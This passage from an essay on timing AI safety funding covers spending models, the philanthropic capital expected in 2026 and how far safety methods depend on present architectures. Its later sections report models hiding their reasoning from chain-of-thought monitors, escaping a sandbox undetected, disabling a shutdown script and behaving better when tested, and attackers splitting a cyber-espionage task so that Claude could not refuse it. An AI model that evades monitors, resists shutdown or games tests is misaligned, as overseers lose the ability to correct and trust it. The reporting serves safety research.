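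**U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt, from t = 0 onwards**

*p(t)* represents the funder's timelines. The discount rate *d*, which Cook set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

### A case worked by hand

A two-period version with invented numbers shows how diminishing returns and arrival dates affect the schedule. A funder has $100 million to spend on research, and AI arrives either in 2029 or later. Money spent now pays for research that is ready in either case. Money held back until after 2029 grows by 44% (about four and a half years at 8.5%), but is wasted if AI arrives in 2029. The amount of research from each period equals the square root of that period's spending in millions of dollars, and the chance of success rises in proportion to total research.

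Suppose first that AI will certainly arrive later and that money does not grow. Spending everything now produces √100 = 10 units of research. Spending half now and half later produces √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 units. Splitting the money produces more because the first dollars spent in each period achieve the most.

Now include the growth, and let *q* be the chance that AI arrives in 2029. If the funder spends $*x* million now, the expected amount of useful research is:

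√x + (1 − q) × √(1.44 × (100 − x))

This is largest when x = 100 / (1 + 1.44 × (1 − q)²). The table uses the chances that people with the broad and short views give to 2029 in the running example.

| Chance that AI arrives in 2029 | Spend now | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41 million | $59 million, which grows to $85 million |
| 30% (broad view) | $59 million | $41 million, which grows to $60 million |
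| 70% (short view) | $89 million | $11 million, which grows to $17 million |

If AI is certain to arrive late, the funder holds back more than half of its money because that money will grow. With a 30% chance of early arrival, the funder spends more than half now. Even a funder who expects AI to arrive early keeps some money back, because the last few million dollars spent now would achieve so little.

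### What the full model recommends

Cook and Corlouer solved their equations numerically for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty mainly by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, which was 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the best average spending per year from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. (Their text gives inconsistent figures for two of the hard cases, so these appear as ranges.)

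| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders at the time were spending at most 3% a year, which is less than even the lowest figures in the table. In every case, the best schedule divides the money about equally between research and influence.

The best spending rate is higher for a hard problem than for an easy one when AI is near, and lower when AI is far away. A funder facing a hard problem and a close deadline has to spend heavily to get off the flat bottom of the S-curve. With decades to spare, the funder can save first and reach the steep part later. Getting the schedule right also matters less in the hard case. An extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by l × Q × (1 − Q), and on the inputs for 2022 this increase was about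 20 times smaller in the hard case than in the easy one. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule improved the chance of success by 38% in the easy case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

The best spending rate rose when *α* was set to 0.5, which makes research easier to divide among many people as it accumulates. It also rose when *α* was set to −0.5, which makes progress depend increasingly on a few problems that few people can solve. Cook and Corlouer found the second result surprising and left it for later work. Neither setting fully represents serial depth, because a funder in the model can always go faster by paying enough. The model therefore probably understates the case for starting a theory programme early.

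They also tested a late warning, or *fire alarm*, which reveals exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder could spend 10% of the remaining money in the last six months, the chance of success rose by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. The best rate of spending before the alarm also went up, although one might expect a funder to save more for the final period. This is probably because Cook expected last-minute money to produce little new research on its own, but expected existing research to make the final effort more productive. The forecasts of November 2026 are a much weaker warning, since they disagree by years and none gives an exact date.

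### How much the recommendation can bear

The model has around 40 inputs that users can set, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In an appendix added a month later, Cook replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and allowed investments to lose value. With these changes, the best schedules that spend the same share every year spent 4% to 6%. If the rate could change once, the best schedule spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results come from few samples, but they are a better guide for an uncertain funder than the 35% figure, which assumes the funder knows AI is both near and hard to make safe.

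Cook and Corlouer consider the treatment of outside research their model's biggest weakness. All research in the model comes from the funder's own spending, so academics and companies contribute nothing unless the user approximates their work by adjusting another input. The model also fixes the returns to spending, although in practice grantmakers can improve them over time by starting organisations and training people. And it doesn't let spending delay AGI, though delay is one of the main things that influence might achieve.

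Michael Dickens's simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives lower rates. With a median arrival date of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade, and with a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years. Dickens assumes that a funder can instantly turn any amount of money into research, so there is no penalty for waiting and then spending a lot at once. He also gives value to money left over after a safe arrival, while Cook and Corlouer give it none. In an earlier draft that gave this money no value, the funder spent a much larger share of the budget each decade. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the money has another good use, as a foundation that also works on global health would say it does.

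Dickens and Cook both modelled people as well as money, treating training and recruitment as investment and direct work as using up the capacity they create. Cook and Corlouer found that a community expecting AGI around 2030 should put 5% to 10% of its capacity into direct work each year, compared with at most 3% for a median of 2040 or 2050. When Dickens assumed a 20% yearly return on building capacity and a 2050 median, the best plan was to do no direct research before 2050. Dickens was not sure that this was the right way to model labour. The model also leaves out how much people learn about recruiting and training by doing research.

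If the best schedule depends so much on timelines, better forecasts might be worth a lot. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast and changing the schedule to match. Cook compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. Moving from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one raised the chance of success by about 40%, and moving the other way raised it by 20%. In discussing the full results, however, Cook writes that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have more to gain, so it isn't clear which mistake is worse.

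A funder whose confidence in one forecast changed by less than 10 percentage points gained little or nothing from a new spending schedule. In the two-period case, a funder who gives 2029 a 30% chance when the right figure is 40% spends $59 million now instead of $66 million, and loses only 0.3% of the expected research. A funder who follows the short view's schedule when the broad view is right loses about 6%. Funders can therefore ignore most monthly revisions to a forecast, but should respond to a change as large as the one many forecasters made in late 2026.

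### Capital and spending in 2026

The amounts of money have changed even more than the forecasts. Cook estimated in 2022 that people connected with effective altruism had about $32 billion, of which at least $4 billion was for AI risk. More than half of the $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks of the model's publication.

The funders listed by Manifund gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The totals count some money twice, because funders also give through one another. Even so, the giving expected in 2026 alone is almost half of all the capital that Cook thought the field had.

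Nobody publishes the total capital committed to AI safety. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. Estimates for all causes are far larger. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports Nan Ransohoff's estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the figure at perhaps $400 billion, but stresses that it depends on the valuations of two volatile companies.

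Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the spending rate. In 2022 Cook assumed that about 15% of effective altruist money was for AI risk. The same share of $370 billion would be $56 billion, and funders would be spending 3.3% of it in 2026. If the committed capital is only $20 billion, they are spending about 9%. The dollar amounts have risen greatly, but the rate may be no higher than in 2022, because much of the new wealth is in shares the owners have not sold.

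Most changes since 2022 favour faster spending. Timelines have shortened, so the first column of the table of rates is now the most relevant, and even its median of 2030 is later than some current forecasts. A larger endowment also raises the best spending rate. When Cook and Corlouer multiplied the starting money by ten, the chance of success roughly doubled, and the funder spent a much higher share of the money each year because it could now reach the steep part of the S-curve.

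The prospect of new donors gives existing ones another reason to give soon. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman describes a $100,000 gift that would increase funding by 9% this year but by only 1% next year. If returns are logarithmic, the gift does nine times as much good now, so waiting makes sense only if the money would grow ninefold in a year. Coefficient Giving adds that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years because they need time to expand, hire and plan. Cari Tuna, one of its two main donors, told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that they try to "move faster to spend down our resources".

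It is less clear how much money the field can use well. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled the money that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders might give to AI safety. In the main scenario it jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. About $20 billion builds up by 2032, and the field catches up in 2033. This model has a narrow definition of AI safety and starts from only $0.22 billion of spending in 2025, less than half of Manifund's total. Funders already expect to spend twice its 2028 limit in 2026, so either the limit is too low or much of the present spending is wasteful. If there is a limit of this kind, it favours spending early on the staff and organisations that would raise it. (The shortage of grant assessors points the same way.)

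The new money could also disappear. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. If their share prices fell, there would be less money for later grants, as happened when Bankman-Fried's fortune collapsed. Donors can reduce this risk by selling some shares early, even if they don't spend the proceeds immediately.

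### Saving for an intelligence explosion

William MacAskill makes the strongest case for waiting in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a discussion with Tom Davidson. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. MacAskill and Davidson think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times as AI advances, and that market prices do not reflect this. They do not see the arrival of AGI as a hard deadline for spending, and think most philanthropic money should be spent during the explosion, when AI workers could remove the difficulty of hiring people.

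Very high returns do make a large difference in the two-period case. If money held back grows tenfold instead of by 44%, the broad-view funder should spend 17% now and the short-view funder 53%. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a draft by MacAskill suggested that large donors might spend 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The broad-view funder would have to expect money to grow about 39-fold to justify spending so little. A smaller return would be enough if money remains somewhat useful after AI arrives, as MacAskill believes.

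Carol N thinks 30% to 50% would be better, mainly because other donors hold AI shares too. Suppose a donor could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year by giving $1 billion. If the donor waits until that money has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others may give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will be about 1%. If the good a donor does depends on that share, the donor would do far more good by giving now.

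That example overstates the loss for AI safety, because most of the new money will go to other causes. If new donors give AI safety $6.84 billion a year, as in PierreChuzeville's main scenario, and that money also grows tenfold, the donor's $10 billion would be about 13% of the total. Giving now would still be about four times as good on Carol N's assumption. But that assumption is strong, because it implies that the field gains nothing overall when everybody's money grows. This would be wrong if AI workers can turn very large sums into useful research.

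Forethought lists other risks of saving, including that new money may crowd out a donor's contribution and that the donor's values may change over a long wait. Donors could guard against a change in values by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. MacAskill also worries that nobody can learn to give away huge sums well without years of practice, however much AI labour is available. This is a serious problem for a plan that leaves most of the spending to a short period at the end. Carol N similarly argues for giving now because early grants show what works and let new organisations build trust.

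The two positions are closer on what to fund first. According to Carol N, MacAskill accepts that there are good opportunities now, perhaps worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks the best are often grants that will help donors give more, and more effectively, during the explosion. Training grantmakers and starting research organisations would be examples. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, so it applies mainly to the few people and foundations whose spending could change how much the whole field receives.

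## How far safety methods depend on present architectures

Research funded now is mostly on the AI systems of 2026, and some of it will be useless if developers build later systems differently. A funder who saves money can spend it on research into whatever systems exist later. How much of the current research remains useful depends on what each method requires of the system it examines.

### What a method needs from the system

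The monitor in the running example needs a model that reasons in text people can read. Probes and steering vectors need a network whose internal activity researchers can record and, for steering, change. Other methods rely on fine-tuning a pretrained model. Developers do this to teach it to refuse harmful requests, and researchers do it to make *model organisms*, models they deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Tests of dangerous capabilities depend least on architecture, because testers only have to set tasks and watch what the system does.

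| What the method needs | Examples | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable written reasoning | Chain-of-thought monitors, reconstructing an incident from a model's reasoning | Models reason without writing, or write text that hides their reasoning |
| Access to internal activity | Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders | The system has no internal activity that these tools can read |
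| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Refusal training, model organisms, theories of how training shapes behaviour | Systems keep learning after release, or acquire their goals in another way |
| Observable behaviour only | Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitors that check actions | Systems recognise tests, or find harmful actions that look harmless |

A change of architecture alone would not break the methods in the last row, but more capable systems could. Resolution's theory depends on the training process, so it is more robust to architectural changes than a chain-of-thought monitor, but it still depends on how developers build AI.

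### Direct and indirect transfer

Safety research can transfer directly to a new kind of system when people apply an existing method to it or repeat an experiment on it. The research can also transfer indirectly, by making language models more trustworthy before people use them to build or oversee their successors.

In 2026, a researcher planning to specialise in the safety of language models worked through both routes and was surprised by how much seemed to transfer directly to other kinds of AI system. The researcher considered systems at least as capable as today's, though not wildly superhuman, that are not built by pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Such systems might, for example, learn mainly by updating a store of memories, get much of their ability from symbolic rules, or learn to pursue goals before they learn much about the world.

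Behavioural evaluations, and the software that runs them, transfer most easily to new architectures. Many training experiments would also be easy to repeat. Researchers could run the hidden-goal exercise on a new system, or train it in environments where it can cheat and see what else it learns to do. AI coding assistants could do much of this work. The design of such an experiment therefore often remains useful, even if the original result applies only to language models.

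The case that interpretability methods will work on new architectures is more speculative. Sparse autoencoders describe a system's activity with a few dictionary items. This might still work, because a general system of any design should need only a small part of its knowledge for a given task. Different systems may also learn similar representations because they learn about the same world. As some evidence of this, researchers have translated between the internal representations of different models without any matched examples. If the similarity extends to new architectures, people could translate an unfamiliar system's internal activity into concepts they know from language models.

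In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose took techniques developed for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, and tested them on two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV. These compress what they have read into a running state instead of looking back over all of it. Most of the techniques still worked, including steering the model's output and reading its developing prediction from the middle layers. The researchers could improve some techniques by using the compressed state. But Mamba and RWKV learn from large amounts of text by the same basic training method as transformers, so the study tested a fairly small change.

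The main objection is that a different system may generalise differently from its training, so researchers could repeat every experiment on it and still learn little about how it would behave in real use. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering language models might not predict how another kind of AI behaves. A model organism might acquire its bad behaviour in a way that would never occur naturally in the new system.

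A larger system can also be unsafe even when the model inside it is safe. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) gives the example of attackers who used Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage. They divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent, so Claude never saw the overall plan and could not refuse it. They also told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company. An AI system of a completely different design could use well-behaved language models in the same way.

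Indirect transfer has its own requirements. Language models that sabotaged safety work could make their successors more dangerous. Even honest models would have to do their best on problems where nobody can easily check the answer, and avoid announcing success too early. If people can train models to do this, the work could pay off even if no language model ever becomes able to take over. (Whether AI systems could finish the safety research themselves is a larger question.)

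Trusted language models could also monitor a more capable successor. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI study, provides some support for this. Weak monitors caught more when they had more computing time to examine a stronger agent, but the extra time helped more when they could read the agent's written reasoning. Such monitoring may therefore work less well on successors that do not reason in text.

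### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Language models reason in text partly because of how transformers work. A standard transformer passes each *token*, a word or piece of a word, through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps of computation the model can do in a row before it produces text. For a longer calculation, it writes an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step.

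Current reasoning models happen to write out some of their reasoning where people can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several rival laboratories and universities called this a unique opportunity for safety, but an imperfect and fragile one. Early measurements were encouraging. *Monitoring monitorability* found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning.

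GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much less reassuring. According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI's documentation states that Astra can control its written reasoning to make detection less likely when it learns that a monitor is present or is told to evade one. It often writes shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

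Astra can also do far more than GPT-5.5 without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on 37 sets of tasks that it had to answer immediately. The researchers estimated its *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Before Astra, they had predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

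The estimate for Astra is rough because many of the tasks were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, and a direct calculation from the main 31 sets gave an implausible 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which reduced the figure to 19 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about a minute and a half, so Astra is still unreliable on most tasks of this kind that take a person more than a few minutes.

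One result from the same tests suggests that visible text can help a model without giving people any information. Adding a sequence of numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they presumably gave the model more room to compute.

The UK's AISI found a similar change in its own tests, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected when it warned of this in May. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that Astra solved, without written steps, maths problems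 that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often they do this without being told to.

A monitor can still be useful without an agent's written reasoning, but Astra's results suggest it would miss nearly half of the sabotage. In two of the 37 sets of tasks, Astra had to detect sabotage in records of an agent's work while wrongly flagging only 1.5% of honest records. It caught 99% of the sabotage in the set that included the agent's reasoning and actions, but only 54% in the set that showed actions alone.

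Monitoring models' actions is getting harder too. UK AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards turned off, but it still refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every attempt that needed the most complicated actions.

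These are problems of capability, and developers can cause them without changing the architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models with lower *perplexity*, which predict text more accurately after pretraining, are better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the link with perplexity and calls for every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. Since laboratories pretrain models largely to improve their predictions, this part of the decline in monitorability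 will be hard to avoid.

Architecture could make the decline much faster. Astra is partly a *looped transformer*, which passes a token through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports studies in which such models performed as well as ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to use more loops. Another technique saves money by discarding much of the reasoning between the original prompt and the last few thousand tokens.

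OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A network of 32 layers that runs twice has the same depth as a 64-layer network that runs once, so *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* considers Astra still close to ordinary transformers. But small differences in depth may matter. Experiments with open models suggested that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's time horizon without written reasoning. If so, twice as many layers would increase it about sixfold. The researchers are not confident in that number, and repeating the same layers probably adds less than adding new ones. Specialists in the theory of computation told Geoffrey Irving of Resolution that a limit on depth helps little unless it is very low.

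Ryan Greenblatt worries that OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later. Published research gives only weak evidence that this would be worthwhile. One model with 3.5 billion parameters was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run 64, but the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how many steps a model can compute in sequence without expressing them in words. If laboratories published this number, outsiders could see when a new architecture threatened monitors that rely on written reasoning.

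Developers could also choose to keep models easier to monitor. *Monitoring monitorability* found that a smaller model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer, and that the smaller model is then easier to monitor but costs more to run. A company that made this choice alone would pay more than its competitors, so Daniel Kokotajlo has asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

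If models' reasoning became less informative, the loss would be especially serious for OpenAI. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that important evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading its reasoning, so OpenAI would lose both a safeguard and part of its evidence that the model needs fewer safeguards.

### The move from game-playing agents to language models

The systems that AI safety researchers study have already changed greatly once. Around 2017, many researchers expected advanced AI to come from agents that learned by trial and error in games and simulations, but language models then became the main route to general ability. People often say that learning from human preferences carried over to language models, while much of the work on toy environments did not.

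Training on human preferences has carried over from simulated robots to language models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A separate network learned to predict the answers, and the agent then trained to get high scores from that network. People needed less than an hour to give the roughly 900 comparisons that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, OpenAI used the same basic method to make GPT-3 follow instructions, with people ranking written answers instead of clips. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

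Engineers had to adapt the method by first training the model on examples written by people, then penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The core idea still worked because it required only that people could compare two outputs, whether backflips or paragraphs.

The claim about toy environments is only partly right. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published a set of small grid worlds, each with a simple safety problem, and argued that an algorithm that behaved unsafely in such simple settings was unlikely to be safe in the real world. Testers of language models now mostly use realistic conversations, software and computer terminals, so the grids themselves have had little direct use.

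The problems identified in the 2017 work have lasted much better than its code. In one grid, an agent could disable the mechanism that interrupted it, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro later disabled a shutdown script. In another, it could break a rule when its supervisor was absent, which resembles Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaving better when it recognised a test. The work's applicable share is therefore high if judged by the problems it identified, but low if judged by its code. These examples were also picked in hindsight because they succeeded. Nobody seems to have counted how much safety research from before language models people still use, and such a count would be better evidence than any of the well-known examples.

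### When another paradigm might arrive

In 2018 Jon Gauthier used the history of city transport to argue that present safety work may not last. In the 1890s, New York had more than 100,000 working horses, whose waste and carcasses threatened public health. Businesses swept crossings, carted away manure and processed carcasses until cars replaced the horses and made these services largely irrelevant. Cars caused collisions, as horses had, but these required different solutions, such as traffic lights and airbags. Safety research could likewise solve problems that later disappear, or solve lasting problems in ways that stop working.

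Gauthier listed assumptions of machine learning that he thought would mostly be obsolete within decades, including that training is separate from use and that models learn by gradually adjusting their parameters. Both are still standard eight years later, though that is too soon to prove him wrong. He accepted that the most philosophical safety research could survive a change of paradigm, but doubted that more practical work could.

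John Wentworth expects AI architectures to change before superintelligence, and looks for principles that would carry over. He also thinks people need to plan ahead only for the hard parts of a problem. Someone going to Australia, for example, should book flights and a hotel in advance, but can work out how to get from the airport to the car-hire office on arrival. By the same reasoning, a tool's dependence on today's architecture matters little if engineers could quickly adapt it to the next one. They may be able to do this with an evaluation, but they could not adapt a chain-of-thought monitor to a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

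Scott Alexander has tried to estimate when the next paradigm will come. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he answers people who think that dangerous AI must be far away because language models cannot become generally intelligent. He uses *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In the version that matches his figures, if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance that the next *r* years bring no breakthrough of the same size is:

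**a / (a + r)**

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a 50% chance of another advance of that size within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the rule gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

Alexander also thinks a new paradigm would spread quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up, but they now have the computing power to scale a new method almost immediately. However, he expects laboratories to avoid risky alternatives as long as making language models larger keeps improving them. That would delay a paradigm change and make it more likely that the first transformative AI is a language model.

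The rule is a weak basis for a forecast because it uses one past interval and ignores what laboratories are working on. It is still useful as a warning about smaller changes. Alexander counts chain of thought as an important advance and dates it to 2024. By the same rule, there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within about two years, and a 25% chance of one within eight months. Such an advance could stop a chain-of-thought monitor from working while leaving most of the present paradigm in place.

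William MacAskill and Mia Taylor have suggested that the present paradigm may be unusually safe. The best argument for this is probably that models' reasoning is readable. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* describes this as extraordinary luck, because each previous generation of language models had been more capable and harder to understand than the last. If the present paradigm is unusually safe, people have a reason to stay with present methods for longer. Transformative AI would also be more dangerous if it arrived late, because it would be more likely to involve another paradigm.

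Nobody has built a system as capable as today's language models in another way, so there is no alternative to compare them with. A different paradigm might have safety advantages that nobody has thought of, just as few people anticipated readable reasoning. If models keep improving at reasoning without text, the present paradigm will lose readable reasoning, its clearest advantage, even if no other paradigm replaces it.

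### How fast research loses its value

Research depreciation puts a number on this loss. For the spending model, Tristan Cook asked how much research on the large language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. The guess was 1% to 30%. A steady yearly rate follows from:

**yearly rate = ln(share still useful) ÷ number of years**

Cook and Corlouer divide by 38 years, but 2022 to 2050 is only 28 years. They also print −0.12 as the rate for both ends of the range, but 30% gives −0.03. Dividing by 28 makes the loss noticeably faster.

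| Share still useful in 2050 | Yearly loss and half-life over 38 years | Yearly loss and half-life over 28 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12%, about 6 years | 16%, about 4 years |
| 30% | 3%, about 22 years | 4%, about 16 years |

In the spending model, safety research as a whole loses 3% of its value each year (Cook's 90% range is 1% to 20%). That is close to the most optimistic rate for research on language models alone. It would be reasonable for a funder whose grants include a lot of general theory, but too low for one who mainly supports monitors. Cook also notes that research can attract talented people to the field and so make later work cheaper, even after its findings are obsolete.

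Research rarely loses its value at a steady rate. A monitor may work well for years and then fail completely when a laboratory changes its models' architecture. If that change is equally likely every year, assuming a steady decline still gives the right average, and a funder who supports many unrelated projects can rely on it. But if the projects all depend on models' written reasoning, they would fail together, and the average would be a poor guide to the funder's actual results.

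### Applicability in the running example

The applicable shares for Project A, the monitor, are invented, but we can use Cook's and Alexander's estimates to check whether they are reasonable. The next table applies Cook's guess over the correct 28 years, starting from Project A's completion in 2027. Its last column uses Alexander's rule, starting from 2026.

| Year | Project A's share | Share implied by Cook's guess | Chance of no advance as large as the transformer |
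|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.9 | 0.72 to 0.92 | 75% |
| 2035 | 0.4 | 0.27 to 0.71 | 50% |
| 2045 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.46 | 32% |

Project A's shares all fall within Cook's range. By 2035 they are also lower than the chance that the paradigm survives, which makes sense because changes too small to end the paradigm can still break the tool. The 2029 figure looks optimistic given the results on Astra.

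With these shares, Project A's score on the broad view is:

30% × 0.9 + 40% × 0.4 + 30% × 0.1 = 0.46

Project B, the theory programme, has a constant share of 0.8, so its earlier score of 1.37 falls to 1.09. The same calculation on the short view gives 0.72 for Project A and 0.52 for Project B.

| View | Project A, timing alone | Project A, with applicability | Project B, timing alone | Project B, with applicability |
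|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.37 | 1.09 |
| Short | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Neither ranking changes, but the probability of 2029 above which the monitor comes out ahead rises from about 51% to about 61%.

On the broad view, this result does not depend much on the exact shares. The theory programme stays ahead as long as more than about a third of its results apply, and even the slowest depreciation in Cook's range raises the monitor's score only to 0.70. The result is more sensitive on the short view, where the monitor scores 0.56 with the fastest depreciation, only slightly above the theory programme's 0.52.

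The constant share for Project B is also questionable, because the likely paradigm depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2029, it will probably be a language model or something close to one. If it has not arrived by 2044, larger language models will probably have proved insufficient, and a theory of how they learn may be less relevant to whatever comes next. Suppose the theory programme's share falls from 0.8 in 2029 to 0.6 in 2035 and 0.4 in 2045. Its score then drops to 0.68 on the broad view, still well above the monitor's, and to 0.36 on the short view, only half the monitor's.

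## Leaving research for AI systems to finish

Project B, the theory programme, scored badly on the short view mainly because it had only a 5% chance of being ready by 2029. That estimate was based on people doing nearly all the work. After a *handoff*, in which people pass safety research to AI systems, those systems might finish in a few years what would take human researchers decades.

AI labour also changes which parts of a programme are worth paying for today. Suppose researchers need eight years to find their results and two more to check them. Finding results twice as fast would save four years, and checking them twice as fast would save one. Now suppose AI systems find results ten times as fast, while people still check them at the old speed. The programme then takes 2.8 years, with 0.8 spent finding results and 2 spent checking them. Doubling the speed of finding results would now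 save less than five months, but doubling the speed of checking would still save a year. A funder who expects this kind of AI help should therefore pay for faster checking, even though finding results faster would be the better purchase without AI.

AI companies already see bottlenecks move in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of the company's researchers' effort and limit progress. Several of its teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen because coding agents now fix many of these problems, and one team has stopped holding them.

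### An unfinished programme as a set of instructions

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a short essay from 2025, argues that research can be valuable even if the people doing it have no hope of finishing. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems that can do alignment research, alone or with people, will appear before it is too late for the research to help.
2. These systems will work on whatever people direct them to, or else on what they themselves judge to be promising.
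3. People can direct them well only towards lines of research that somebody already partly understands.
4. Partial progress made now therefore gives people more directions to choose from and a better basis for choosing, and leaves less to the AI systems' own judgement.

A research programme decades from practical use can therefore be worth advancing in the last years, or even months, before AI takes over research. This holds even if AI will probably reach that point soon. The essay applies this conclusion mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability and AI control methods are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

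Readers disagreed about who would instruct the AI systems. One pointed out that a laboratory's AI workforce will pursue only what the laboratory's leaders, or the AI systems they defer to, consider worthwhile. If they don't respect a theorist's work, it may never be continued. Another replied that outsiders can use the public models, as they do now. But once laboratories have largely automated their own research, they may keep most of their computing power for it, and they may stop giving the public access to models that would be too useful for cyberattacks. Theorists who want AI systems to continue their work should therefore try to make it credible to at least one laboratory.

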